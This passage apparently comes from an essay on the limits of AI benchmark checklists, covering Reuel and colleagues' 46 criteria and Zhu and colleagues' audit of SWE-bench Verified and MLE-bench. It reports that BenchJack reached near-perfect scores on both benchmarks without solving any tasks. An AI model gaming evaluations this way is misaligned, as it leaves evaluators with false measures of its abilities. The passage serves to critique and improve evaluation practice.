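Reuel and colleagues discuss version numbers and resistance to gaming, but left both out of the scoring, along with other points that depend on context or are hard for outsiders to verify. A benchmark could therefore meet all 46 criteria and still contain a large shortcut. They call these criteria a minimum standard and acknowledge that it would take experts in each field to judge whether a benchmark measures what it should.

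Even a checklist that covers the right problem can miss it if the reviewer doesn't look hard enough. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist in 2025, they found no vulnerabilities in the implementation of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, or MLE-bench, a test of machine learning work. They rated both evaluation processes secure. Less than a year later, BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on both benchmarks without solving any tasks.
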